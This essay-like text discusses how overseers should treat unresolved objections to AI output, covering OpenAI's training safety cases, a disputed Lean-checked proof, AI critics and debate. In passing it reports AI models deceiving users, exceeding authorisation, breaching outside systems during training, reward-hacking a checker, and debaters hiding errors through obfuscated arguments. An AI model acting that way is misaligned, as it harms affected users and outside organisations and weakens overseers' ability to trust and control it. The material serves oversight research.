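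Trębacz and colleagues chose to miss some bugs so that a larger share of the comments would be correct. They reason that developers stop using a slow or noisy tool, and then it catches nothing. During training, when automated checks score a model's code, they instead try to catch as many mistakes as possible and tolerate false alarms, which do not interrupt a developer at that stage. They warn against using one verifier for both purposes, because a model trained to satisfy an over-sensitive check may learn to write overly cautious code.

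The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's Codex system, and 46% of those comments led the author to change the code. For pull requests written by people, 53% of comments led to a change. Neither 46% nor 53% measures how often the comments were right. An author may ignore a correct comment about a trivial flaw, or change sound code because that is quicker than arguing.

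The formula determines which objections to raise, but the consequences it weighs also help to set the default when a developer has investigated a comment and still can't tell whether it is right. Merging is reasonable for most changes, because tests may catch the bug and the team can restore the earlier version. But an unresolved comment should block a change that permanently deletes customer records. A team can set such rules in advance for particular parts of its code. Trębacz and colleagues already let teams adjust the balance between missed bugs and false alarms by writing instructions for a whole repository or a single package.

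### Frontier training, where the developer has to make the case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies them to developers of the most advanced AI, who should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. A critic then only has to show that the developer's argument is inadequate, not that the system is dangerous.

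OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, places this burden on the developer before the model is finished. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. Without it, the run would stop. It is less clear how convincing the documentation must be. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

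The guidelines give several senior managers a veto over each run. IT之家 lists the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Suppose three managers judge independently, and each would veto 10% of safe runs and 60% of unsafe ones. Together they would stop 94% of unsafe runs and 27% of safe ones. In practice they would read the same documents and work for the same company, so their mistakes would overlap and both figures would be lower.

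The four questions explain most of the difference from code review. A developer can usually stop a training run safely, because it can be saved and restarted later. An AI agent that escapes during training can do irreversible damage. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Singh reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

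Much of the harm from an unsafe run falls on people outside the company, so a developer that counts only its own losses will choose too lenient a default. Suppose an unsafe run would cause a loss of 10 to the developer and 90 to everyone else, and stopping a safe run would cause the developer a loss of 20. If the developer counted only its own losses, it would continue whenever it thought the run was more than 33% likely to be safe, but that threshold would rise to 83% if it counted everyone's losses.

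The blogger thezvi discusses this problem in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, using a complaint by Sean Heelan. Heelan says OpenAI has decided that training must go ahead while the company tries to minimise incidents. He thinks training should be allowed only with a guarantee that it won't interfere with other businesses or public infrastructure. The blogger finds that too strict if the damage is limited and OpenAI can easily pay for it and does. This exception doesn't cover potentially catastrophic damage, because a promise to pay is worthless if the bill could exceed everything the company owns.

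The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted that the September guidelines covered reinforcement learning but not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company also required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before its release.

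### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026, the day OpenAI announced its proof, Howlett wrote in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that the Lean check "all but guarantees its correctness". NPR later found that few mathematicians doubted the proof, because Lean had checked it. Bastounis and colleagues accept the check as a reason to trust the theorem, but not as a reason to trust the written argument.

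The dispute over Lemma 8.6 is about how much smoothness it requires. The lemma undoes a kind of differentiation, and the paper proves its estimate by splitting the input function into waves, each labelled by a pair of whole numbers k. Undoing the differentiation can enlarge a wave by a factor of about 1 + |k|, while controlling four additional derivatives of the input shrinks it by about (1 + |k|)⁴. This leaves a factor of (1 + |k|)⁻³. In two dimensions, the sum over all the waves is finite whenever the power of decay is above 2, so the written argument for four derivatives seems to work. The Lean proof takes a different route, which leaves a fourth power instead of a third and uses a fifth derivative.

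This calculation supports the written estimate without Lean, but it covers only one step of a long paper. The other mismatch that Bastounis and colleagues describe in detail is harder to assess. It concerns inequality (10.19), which helps to prove that a solution is unique. The written version bounds a pressure term using one measure of the difference between two possible solutions. The Lean version also uses the gradient of that difference, and the written inequality doesn't follow from it by simple substitution, so the Lean code doesn't confirm the inequality as written.

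Mismatches arise because an AI system translating a proof into Lean revises its Lean proof until Lean accepts it, and Lean checks only whether that proof establishes the theorem. If the written argument contains an error, the system can succeed by using a different argument in Lean. Bastounis and colleagues argue that OpenAI's written proof needs the same peer review as any other, and they suspect that it contains more mismatches. Based on a preliminary examination, they also think substantial mismatches are very likely in OpenAI's related proof about the Euler equations.

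In late October, *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) still called the result a "seeming resolution" of the problem. OpenAI could remove the mismatch in Lemma 8.6 by proving the four-derivative estimate in Lean, or by changing the paper to require five derivatives and checking every later step that uses the lemma.

Accepting the theorem is the better default for a writer who wants to cite it. The computer check is strong evidence, a mistaken citation does little harm, and the writer can correct it later. The objection about Lemma 8.6 doesn't affect such a citation, but a writer citing the lemma itself shouldn't say that Lean has verified it as the paper states it.

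Building on the result requires more care. A researcher who needs only the theorem can rely on the Lean proof. One who needs a particular estimate or method from the paper should treat it as unproven until someone has checked it, because a month of checking could prevent two years of work on a false lemma. For Lemma 8.6, the researcher could also use the five-derivative version, which Lean has verified.

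AI can speed up some of this checking. When Bastounis and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies in Lemma 8.6, it described the mismatch in under four minutes, though they had told it which lemma worried them. They describe checking such mismatches by hand as delicate and highly time-consuming. A researcher may also struggle to tell which parts of a proof matter. Aryal measured 96 projects from OpenAI's library of formal proofs and found that 40% of the proofs were longer with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% in mathlib, Lean's main library.

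A prize committee should withhold the award while a serious objection remains open. Prize money and public credit are hard to take back, and a delay of a year or two does little harm to anyone except the claimant. Even a committee that was certain the theorem is true would have good reason to wait, because it also has to settle matters that Lean can't check, including disputes over what the prize question means and who deserves credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of a method he was developing with Levent Alpöge and had adopted it. Sebastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, told reporters that the company had not used their prompts, models or proof, according to Howlett.

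### Whether strict defaults cause paralysis

There is a good case for strict defaults when the stakes are high, because a delay can be reversed but the harm can't. The main argument against them is that someone can always find another doubt that nobody can settle. Suppose a safety case for a safe system contains 50 claims, and each independently has a 5% chance of attracting an unresolvable objection. A rule that stops the project whenever any objection remains unresolved would then stop 92% of safe projects.

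OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that strict defaults can be costly without stopping all work. In August the company announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI said that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays", and estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. The company announced another halt in September, covering its most capable models, but Singh reported that training resumed on 1 October with additional safeguards.

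This is weak evidence about a strict default, because the company that wanted to resume also decided when its safeguards were good enough. Three weeks after the restart, the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. The restart may have been reasonable despite them, but it doesn't show that a strict, independent reviewer would have allowed it.

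OpenAI avoided some of the delay by barring its models from the internet during frontier training, which reduced the harm a model could cause even if nobody could prove it was well behaved. An overseer can often limit what depends on a disputed answer in a similar way. A company that can't tell whether new software is safe can try it on a copy of its data, and a mathematician who can't settle a lemma can publish a result that openly assumes it.

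The harm done by delay also depends on what people can use instead. OpenAI held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it deceived users more often than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond what they had authorised. As thezvi pointed out, the predecessor was less than a month old, so users lost little by waiting. A developer may still lose business to a competitor. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, OpenAI said that pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it didn't know whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. It argued that common standards would remove this disadvantage. But when we set a default for the public, we shouldn't count a developer's lost sales in full as harm from delay, because customers who switch to an equally safe rival still get a useful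 product.

### Who decides that the stakes are high

If a strict default applies only to high-stakes decisions, whoever classifies the decision may determine the outcome. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires adequate safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, and also during development for those with "Critical" capability. OpenAI assigns these levels. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 while its models approached or crossed the thresholds. OpenAI said it was making its safeguards tougher, but a company with that power could also relax them when they became expensive.

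How an incident is defined matters as much as the threshold for responding to it. In OpenAI's September guidelines, more severe incidents lead to stronger responses. The blogger thezvi wants an incident to count as soon as a model attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it. If only successful attempts count, a model could try and fail to escape ten times without triggering a stronger response.

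In November OpenAI signed agreements giving four independent assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, some access to the evidence. Their work is meant to complement OpenAI's safety cases. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes this but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI can ask for confidential details to be removed, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

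Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, have also proposed common limits for all developers. Each company would have to prove its safeguards were adequate before its models crossed a set level of capability. InfoCom reports that the proposal leaves enforcement open. OpenAI wants to base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code.

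Simple facts about an action are easier to check than a general judgement of its importance. An organisation could classify a decision as high-stakes if the action would permanently delete data, give an AI system access to computers outside the company, or expose people to physical danger. An outsider can check each of these without estimating how capable the model is. The organisation should also classify the decision before it sees the model's answer, because a team that wants to go ahead will find it easier to call the stakes low once it knows a high rating would stop the project.

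## Accept unless an objection is upheld: what the critic must show

The most lenient default accepts an answer unless the overseer upholds an objection to it, so the critic carries both the burden of production and the burden of persuasion.

Two main arguments support this default. Checking one alleged error is usually much easier than checking a whole answer, so a critic with a sound objection can normally prove it. AI critics also allege many errors that don't exist, so rejecting answers because of unproven objections would mean rejecting many correct ones.

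### Checking one alleged error

One competition problem concerns a large rectangle divided into smaller ones, no three of which share a corner. An AI solution claimed that every cut must then run all the way across the large rectangle, and expert annotators marked the solution as correct. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) re-examined it in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* and gave a counterexample. A square is divided into top and bottom halves, and a vertical cut divides only the bottom half in two. The vertical cut stops in the middle of the square, where only two of the three rectangles have a corner. Anyone can check this by drawing it, although the annotators missed the error when they read the whole solution.

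Marro and colleagues call a subject "witness-admitting" if wrong answers contain errors that someone can demonstrate from a short excerpt. They cite theoretical work by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), which shows that a judge with limited computing power can settle disputes between stronger systems about many problems that the judge could not solve alone.

Nie and colleagues compared the two tasks using gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The model judged whole solutions to research problems and, separately, individual errors that a critic had proposed. They measured how often it gave a higher rejection score to a case that deserved rejection than to one that did not. Guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.68 on whole solutions and 0.90 on proposed errors. Another AI model, GPT-6 Astra, decided which proposed errors were serious, so the 0.90 partly measures agreement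 between two AI systems.

Some errors can't be demonstrated briefly. If a proof relies on a true lemma without proving it, the critic has no counterexample to offer. If an answer claims that an object exists without constructing it, the critic may have to show that no such object exists. Even a short excerpt can require specialist knowledge to judge, as in the Lie group dispute. A critic who suspects an error but cannot locate it has nothing for the overseer to check.

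### How often critics invent errors

Early work on AI critics aimed to help people find mistakes. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders and colleagues (2022) trained language models to criticise summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but people still had to decide which ones to believe.

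In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) trained a critic to review code. It caught more bugs than the human reviewers they hired, but it also reported bugs that did not exist, which could mislead people into mistakes they would not have made alone. People working with the critic reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the critic did by itself.

Newer models still have this problem. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on checking 888 AI-written proofs that experts had already assessed. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 95 valid proofs. In 94 of these cases it was too strict, often treating a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a serious error. Most of these objections were therefore exaggerated rather than invented, but they had the same effect on the verdict.

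A critic can also correctly reject a proof for the wrong reason. GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the invalid proofs, but the figure fell to 55% when Kong and colleagues also required its explanation to match the experts' analysis. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore came with a mistaken or incomplete objection.

### What counts as proof of an error

Marro and colleagues use this default to define correctness. They fix a set of critics and a verifier with a limited budget. An answer is "critique-resilient" if no critic produces a claim that the answer is incorrect or obscure that the verifier upholds within that budget. An answer that is critique-resilient against weak critics can therefore fail against stronger ones.

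Each critique must make one of three kinds of claim and support it with a witness. The verifier must never uphold an invalid witness, but it doesn't have to recognise every valid one, so a critic's objection can fail even when its witness is valid.

| Claim | What the witness might be | Result if upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | A counterexample, a failing test or a contradiction within the answer | The answer loses |
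| Obscurity | A major claim without a justification, or a symbol without a definition | The answer loses |
| Ill-posedness | Two incompatible readings of the question | The question is dropped |

The critic has to identify the right error. If a critic calls a proof circular when its real fault is a missing case, the objection fails and the answer wins, even if the judges can see the missing case. This rule makes sense in a contest that measures how well models find errors. An overseer deciding whether to use the proof should not follow the rule, because the proof is still faulty.

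A critique with several objections succeeds if one of them identifies a real and important error, even if the others are wrong. Complaints about style do not count as such errors. This rule could reward critics for listing dozens of guesses, so the judges may reject a critique that makes too many claims, though no critic in the experiment tried listing guesses.

The model may defend its answer in a debate, but the judges rule on the answer as the model first wrote it. If the model supplies a missing argument during the debate, it confirms that the critic was right. This rule is stricter than the First Proof grading, which passed solutions whose errors the writer could easily correct.

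Nie and colleagues give their critic a similar list of requirements. Before reporting an error, the critic has to quote the passage, explain why the step fails and trace how the failure affects the conclusion. It must also leave out anything a competent reader could repair without a new idea. A human critic could follow the same requirements, and an overseer could return any objection that doesn't meet them.

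### When an answer loses for being uncheckable

Without obscurity claims, a model could protect a weak argument by leaving out its weakest step, because a critic can't give a counterexample to a calculation that isn't written down. An obscurity claim lets the critic point to the gap. If the judges agree that the gap prevents checking, the model loses even if its answer is right.

Suppose a model's answer includes the claim that a long computation confirms the result, but not the computation itself. The critic only has to show that nobody can check the result with reasonable effort. The critic still has the burden of persuasion, but that question is much easier to settle than whether the result is wrong.

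Whether a proof is too obscure to check depends on who is reading it. A student might be unable to check a proof that a specialist could check in an hour, so a rule that lets critics object on grounds of obscurity should state what the overseer is expected to know and how long the check may take. Otherwise a critic could defeat almost any advanced proof by choosing an inexperienced reader.

When Nie and colleagues check solutions to research problems, they count a gap as minor if the solution states the claim it needs and gives a coherent route to it, even if the missing derivation would be hard to supply. For one set of competition problems, however, they count any missing nontrivial argument as a serious error. The objection "you have not proved Lemma 3" could therefore be grounds for rejecting a competition solution but not a research proof.

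The better rule depends on whether an expert will read every accepted proof. If so, discarding a promising one over a missing derivation could waste a discovery. But if people will rely on the answer without further review, an upheld obscurity claim should block it, because nobody else will fill the gap.

### An experiment with eight models

Marro and colleagues tested their rules on eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, for a total of 352. A question counted only if the model's own answer to it survived criticism from all the other models. After up to five attempts at each, 271 questions passed. The four strongest models succeeded in all 44 areas, while GPT-3.5 succeeded in eight.

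The other seven models then tried each of the 271 questions, with the model that had written the question as the only critic. If the critic objected to an answer, it and the answering model could debate for up to five turns each, and the remaining six models judged the objection. A unanimous ruling was final. If the judges disagreed, the objection went to a person with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science, who could use any tool, including AI.

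One weak judge could therefore send a simple case to a person. In one debate, a model admitted that it had misnamed a mathematical norm (a measure of size). Five judges upheld the objection. GPT-3.5 ruled for the answer, even though its own explanation mentioned the admission.

The 271 questions produced 1,897 cases. The models failed to answer in 78 of them, and the critics accepted 1,201 answers and objected to the other 618. The judges unanimously upheld 566 objections, rejected 10 and sent 44 to people. These add up to 620, not 618, so one of the published figures must be slightly wrong. In the final count, the answering models won 1,226 cases and lost 671. Subtracting the 78 failures to answer from the losses leaves 593 upheld objections, 96% of all those raised.

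This can be consistent with the claim that critics invent many errors. Each critic had checked and revised its critique before submitting it, and many of the answers were wrong, both of which make an objection more likely to be right. The same critic's objections would be much less reliable if it reviewed a better model. Suppose a critic objects to 90% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. If a third of the answers are wrong, 90% of its objections will be correct, but if only 2% are wrong, just 27% will be.

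The 96% also depends on the AI judges, which settled more than nine in ten objections without human involvement. When Marro and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-5.4, review the critics' verdicts, it disagreed with 4% to 12% of them, depending on the critic. Some of the upheld objections may therefore have been mistaken.

The experiment used about 90 hours of human labelling. People ruled on 61 claims in the main run and 125 from preliminary work and earlier attempts to write questions. If the 90 hours cover all 186, each claim took about half an hour on average.

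Marro and colleagues used the results to rank the models. They assumed that an answer survives with probability 1/(1 + e^−(s − d)), where s is the strength of the answering model and d is the difficulty of the question. The probability is 50% when s equals d and 88% when s is greater by 2. The rankings had correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with scores on three mathematics competitions. When they fitted the formula to some of the questions, it predicted 92% of the results on the others, compared with 65% for a simple baseline.

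They also found that replacing the human adjudicators with weak models had almost no effect on the rankings. But people had settled only about 44 of the 1,897 cases, so even quite different rulings could not have changed the rankings much.

### How many objections stayed unresolved

Marro and colleagues do not report how many disputes they dropped as unresolved, but their totals imply that they dropped none in the main comparison. The 271 valid questions, with seven answers each, make 1,897 cases, and the ranking counts each as a win or a loss.

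This is probably because the people who judged the questions were able to answer them. One question asked for the singular points and genus of a given curve, a standard exercise for someone trained in algebraic geometry. The experiment supports the idea that people and AI judges can rule on specific objections, but it provides no evidence about what happens when they can't, because that did not happen.

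Nie and colleagues' system has no "unresolved" ruling. Under its instructions, wrongly failing an answer is worse than missing an error, and an objection counts as "not real" if any of its necessary conditions remains unchecked. An objection the system can't verify therefore never blocks an answer.

### OSVERIFY, which searches for errors and then checks them

Nie and colleagues designed the OSVERIFY system to reduce the number of AI solutions that human experts have to read. It uses separate components to find errors and to confirm them.

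The error proposer looks for as many possible errors as it can. It reads the whole solution, then splits it into two parts and each of those into two, and searches every piece for mistakes. At this stage it doesn't matter much if some of the errors it reports aren't real.

The validator is then given the problem, the full solution and one alleged error. It classifies the error as not real, minor or substantial, and repeats this judgement 16 times. The solution's score is the highest share of "substantial" votes that any single error receives, so weak objections don't add up. OSVERIFY rejects the solution if the score reaches a threshold.

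Repeating the judgement matters because a single AI check is often wrong. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) labelled 788 steps of mathematical solutions by hand. One AI check agreed with their labels on 76% of the steps, while a majority vote of 16 checks agreed on 89%.

The threshold sets the balance between the two kinds of mistake. Nie and colleagues cap over-rejection, for example at 5% of correct solutions, then choose the threshold that rejects the most wrong solutions within that cap. They reason that correct solutions to hard research problems are rare, so rejecting one could lose an important discovery.

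They compared OSVERIFY with voting, in which a model judges the whole solution 16 times. The table gives the share of wrong solutions that each method rejected when over-rejection was capped at 5%. Putnam100 and Hard2Verify contain competition problems, and FirstProof-Eval contains research problems. The trained validator had extra practice at telling serious errors from minor or imaginary ones.

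| Test set | Model used for checking | Voting | OSVERIFY | OSVERIFY with trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | gpt-oss-120b | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify | gpt-oss-120b | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval | gpt-oss-120b | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |
| Putnam100 | gpt-5-mini | 58.1% | 82.9% | – |
| Hard2Verify | gpt-5-mini | 82.9% | 85.7% | – |
| FirstProof-Eval | gpt-5-mini | 42.6% | 60.0% | – |

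OSVERIFY did better than voting in every comparison. Extra votes would not have closed the gap, because a model that misunderstands a proof will often misunderstand it in the same way each time. On Putnam100, raising the number of votes from 16 to 64 left the voting result almost unchanged, at about 40%.

The test sets are small, however. Putnam100 has 50 right solutions, so a 5% cap allows only two of them to be rejected, and each of the other sets allows only one. Nie and colleagues also chose the thresholds using the same solutions they tested on, which tends to overstate how well both methods perform. They then ran a fairer test on Putnam100, using a threshold set on 100 other right solutions. OSVERIFY rejected 78% of the wrong solutions and 4% of the right ones, while voting rejected no solutions at all.

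The cap can also be too strict for the system to be useful. When Nie and colleagues allowed no over-rejection on Putnam100, OSVERIFY with the untrained gpt-oss-120b could not reject any wrong solutions, while the trained validator still rejected 86% of them.

### How much human review this saves

Let p be the share of solutions that are right, t the share of wrong solutions that the system rejects, and f the share of right solutions that it rejects. Nie and colleagues show that the number of solutions an expert has to read for each right one that gets through is

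1 + (1 − p)(1 − t) / (p(1 − f)).

The 1 in the formula is the right solution, and the rest is the number of wrong solutions that get through for each right one. If 50 of 1,000 solutions are right (p = 0.05) and f = 0.05, then 47.5 right solutions get through on average. With OSVERIFY's Putnam100 result for gpt-oss-120b (t = 0.704), about 281 wrong solutions also get through, so an expert reads about 6.9 solutions for each right one. With voting (t = 0.384), about 585 wrong solutions get through, and the expert reads about 13.3 for each right one. With no filter, the expert would read 20.

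The saving is smaller on research problems. The FirstProof-Eval results for the same model give 9.4 readings with OSVERIFY and 13.8 with voting. The saving also shrinks when correct solutions are common. If half of the solutions are correct, the Putnam100 results give 1.3 readings with OSVERIFY and 1.6 with voting, so the extra computation may not be worthwhile.

### Errors in published mathematics

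Nie and colleagues also ran OSVERIFY, with stronger models, on 11 OpenAI preprints that each claimed to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics. It found mistakes in all 11, and human experts confirmed them. The main conclusions still held after revisions.

This is good evidence that AI critics can find real errors a paper's producers have missed. It is weaker evidence that they can do so efficiently, because Nie and colleagues do not report how many false alarms the system raised on the same papers. The review would have been much less useful if the experts had to dismiss 50 false alarms for each real error than if they had to dismiss two.

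OSVERIFY has also correctly accepted answers. Used with an AI system that solves mathematical problems, it passed proofs of three open conjectures related to the Langlands program, which connects number theory with other parts of mathematics. Experts later confirmed the proofs.

### Surviving the critics is not the same as being right

The main weakness of this default is that it accepts a wrong answer whenever the critics miss its errors. Marro and colleagues looked for such answers by comparing pairs of surviving answers to the same question. GPT-5.4 judged 160 of 3,779 pairs (4.2%) incompatible, meaning that at least one answer in each pair was wrong. The rate was 14% to 19% for pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5, and at most 0.4% for pairs of answers from the four strongest models.

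Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that fewer wrong answers will survive as models improve. The test can't detect every wrong answer, though, because two models may make the same mistake. Many of the questions also asked for a proof of a given statement, and a faulty proof would count as compatible with a sound one because the two don't contradict each other.

Their other figures suggest that more wrong answers survived. At least 152 of Llama 4 Maverick's answers to the 271 questions survived (56%), but GPT-5.4 judged only 44.5% of the model's answers correct. For GPT-3.5, at least 23% survived and 15.7% were judged correct. The percentages may not cover exactly the same answers, and GPT-5.4 can be wrong too. But if they are roughly comparable, about a fifth of Llama's surviving answers and nearly a third of GPT-3.5's were wrong.

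A surviving answer is hard to interpret because the question may have been easy or the critic may have missed an error. Marro and colleagues considered giving each model separate scores for writing hard questions and for finding errors, but found that wins and losses alone can't separate the two skills. An overseer who sees only that nobody upheld an objection has the same difficulty.

The quality of the critic therefore matters a lot. In the tests by Kong and colleagues, GPT-5.5 accepted 27% of invalid proofs and Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 62%. Adding critics should help, but their mistakes are likely to overlap. Gaps in reasoning and incomplete arguments made up 88% of the invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 missed, and 84% of those that a much weaker model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, missed.

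A model can also learn to exploit a particular critic. Rahman and colleagues trained models using rewards from an AI checker, and some learned to end their answers with an unrelated problem they had already solved. The checker assessed the added problem and gave full marks, while the models' accuracy on real tests fell almost to zero. Surviving a critic's review is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is correct when the model has trained against that critic.

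Whether it is safe to accept the survivors depends on what share of the answers were right to begin with. In the example with 50 right solutions out of 1,000, only 14% of the solutions that passed OSVERIFY would be right. That would justify asking an expert to review them, but not using them without further review. If 800 of the 1,000 were right and the error rates stayed the same, 93% of the survivors would be right.

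Suppose accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one. With OSVERIFY's results on Putnam100, accepting every surviving answer is then better than rejecting them all if more than about 24% of the original answers are right. If accepting a wrong answer is ten times as bad, more than about 76% of the original answers have to be right. An organisation that doesn't know this share for its own problems can't tell whether accepting the survivors is reasonable.

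An accepted answer should also be open to later review. Marro and colleagues list this as an advantage of their method, since stronger critics can revisit the same questions. An organisation can make this possible by recording which critics reviewed an answer and how much time they had. OSVERIFY found a mistake in mathematicians' draft proof about the Manin constant, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years, after human review and 12 rounds of AI review had missed it.

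## What to do when an error cannot be located

A critic can have good reason to think that an argument fails without knowing which step is wrong. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that this often happened when people debated physics questions in front of judges who knew less physics. The debater defending the wrong answer could build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could find, although both knew that the conclusion was false. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Claiming that the argument is obscure doesn't help the critic, because every step may be clearly written.

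Their method for building such an argument is simple. Suppose F is false and a debater has to defend it. The debater picks a statement A that seems about 50% likely to be true, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the conditional is false because F is false. If A is false, the conditional counts as true in formal logic. The debater then splits each claim in the same way. To defend A, for example, the debater picks a new statement B and claims both "if B, then A" and "if that conditional holds, then A". After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims. Exactly one is false, and nobody has any reason to suspect one more than another.

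### An argument with 100 steps

Suppose an argument has 100 necessary steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being sound. The chance that the whole argument is sound is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The argument probably contains an error, but a critic who challenges any particular step will be wrong 99% of the time.

Checking a few steps hardly changes this. If the overseer checks ten steps and finds them all sound, the chance that the whole argument is sound rises from 37% to 40%. If accepting a wrong answer is ten times as bad as rejecting a right one, the threshold for accepting is about 91%, and the overseer would have to check 91 of the 100 steps to reach it. (This assumes that the task was to write a proof, so an unsound argument is a wrong answer.)

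The same difficulty arose with honest arguments in the physics debates. Barnes and Christiano found that the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a single claim for the honest debater to win, which they thought was probably too demanding.

### Why both simple defaults fail

Suppose an overseer receives 200 arguments of 100 steps each. Half are sound, and each of the others contains one false step that nobody can find except by luck. The critic may challenge one step in each argument.

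If the critic must locate the error, about one of the 100 flawed arguments fails and the other 99 pass. If the critic only has to say "there is an error somewhere", it can say so about all 200 arguments, and all 100 sound ones fail. Sound and flawed arguments look almost the same to the overseer. In both cases, one side says that an error is unlikely and the other says that it is too likely to ignore, and even in a flawed argument, a randomly chosen step is correct 99% of the time.

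The objection can still be useful if the critic has a known record. Suppose the critic has raised the objection "there is an error somewhere" against 80% of past flawed arguments and 20% of past sound ones. The same objection to a new argument would then divide the odds that the argument is sound by four, so a 50% chance would fall to 20%. Barnes and Christiano point out that an honest debater's confidence may come from long experience that is hard to explain to a judge. A measured record lets the overseer use that experience without an explanation, provided the record comes from arguments of the same kind.

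### Asking for shorter or more checkable reasoning

The overseer could send a long argument back and ask for a shorter one. If each step is 99% likely to be sound, an argument of a hundred steps has a 37% chance of being sound, while one of ten steps has a 90% chance. The model has to find an argument with fewer places to go wrong. If it merely merges every ten steps into one, each new step has a 90% chance of being sound, and the whole argument still has a 37% chance.

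The overseer could instead ask for every step in enough detail to check. The protocol that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published in 2024 depends on this detail, and it lets an honest debater win without doing much more computation than a dishonest one. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), a model writing software would have to document how and why every piece of its code works, so thoroughly that the documentation already answers any plausible criticism.

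Checking every claim in an argument can take a very long time. If a model breaks a claim into ten smaller ones, and repeats this for six levels in total, the bottom level contains a million claims. A person who spent one minute on each would need about eight working years. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds that an argument detailed enough for a human to judge may be too long even for the AI system to write, although the system's own computation was short.

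Accepting only reasoning that can be checked also excludes much of what experts know. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in far more answers than they could prove step by step to a layperson. A doctor may recognise a disease from thousands of earlier cases without being able to give a chain of deductions. Rejecting every such answer would lose a lot of useful knowledge if most of them are right.

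The demand works best in mathematics, because a computer can check a formal proof of any length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could require Lean proofs for mathematical claims and use debate for other claims. The formal proof must still establish the claim that people intend to use, and the dispute over OpenAI's Lemma 8.6 shows that it may not.

### Asking for an independent derivation

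A critic who can't find the false step may be able to show in another way that the conclusion is wrong. Suppose a model outputs an argument that a 617-digit number is prime. The argument splits the possible factors into ranges and makes a separate claim for each range that it contains no factor. The critic runs a standard primality test, which quickly shows that the number is not prime, so at least one of the claims must be false. To identify a false claim, the critic would have to locate a factor, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that for numbers of this size.

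The weight given to a conflicting derivation should depend on its length. Suppose the critic contradicts the 100-step argument with a ten-step one, each of whose steps is also 99% likely to be sound. Since the two arguments can't both be sound, there is an 86% chance that only the short one is, a 5% chance that only the long one is, and a 9% chance that neither is. The overseer can therefore reject the long argument without learning where it went wrong.

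If the critic's derivation also has 100 steps, the conflict doesn't favour either side. The model can reply that one of the critic's steps must be wrong, without identifying which. Barnes and Christiano note that a dishonest debater could say this even about the proof that the primality test works. The honest debater might answer that checking this proof is much easier than factoring the number, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is evidence that it has none, while failing to find a factor is only weak evidence that the dishonest argument is sound. Barnes and Christiano accept that this could persuade a judge in the case of prime numbers, but they found no equally clear difference between the honest and dishonest arguments in their physics debates. They add that people have believed some incorrect proofs for years.

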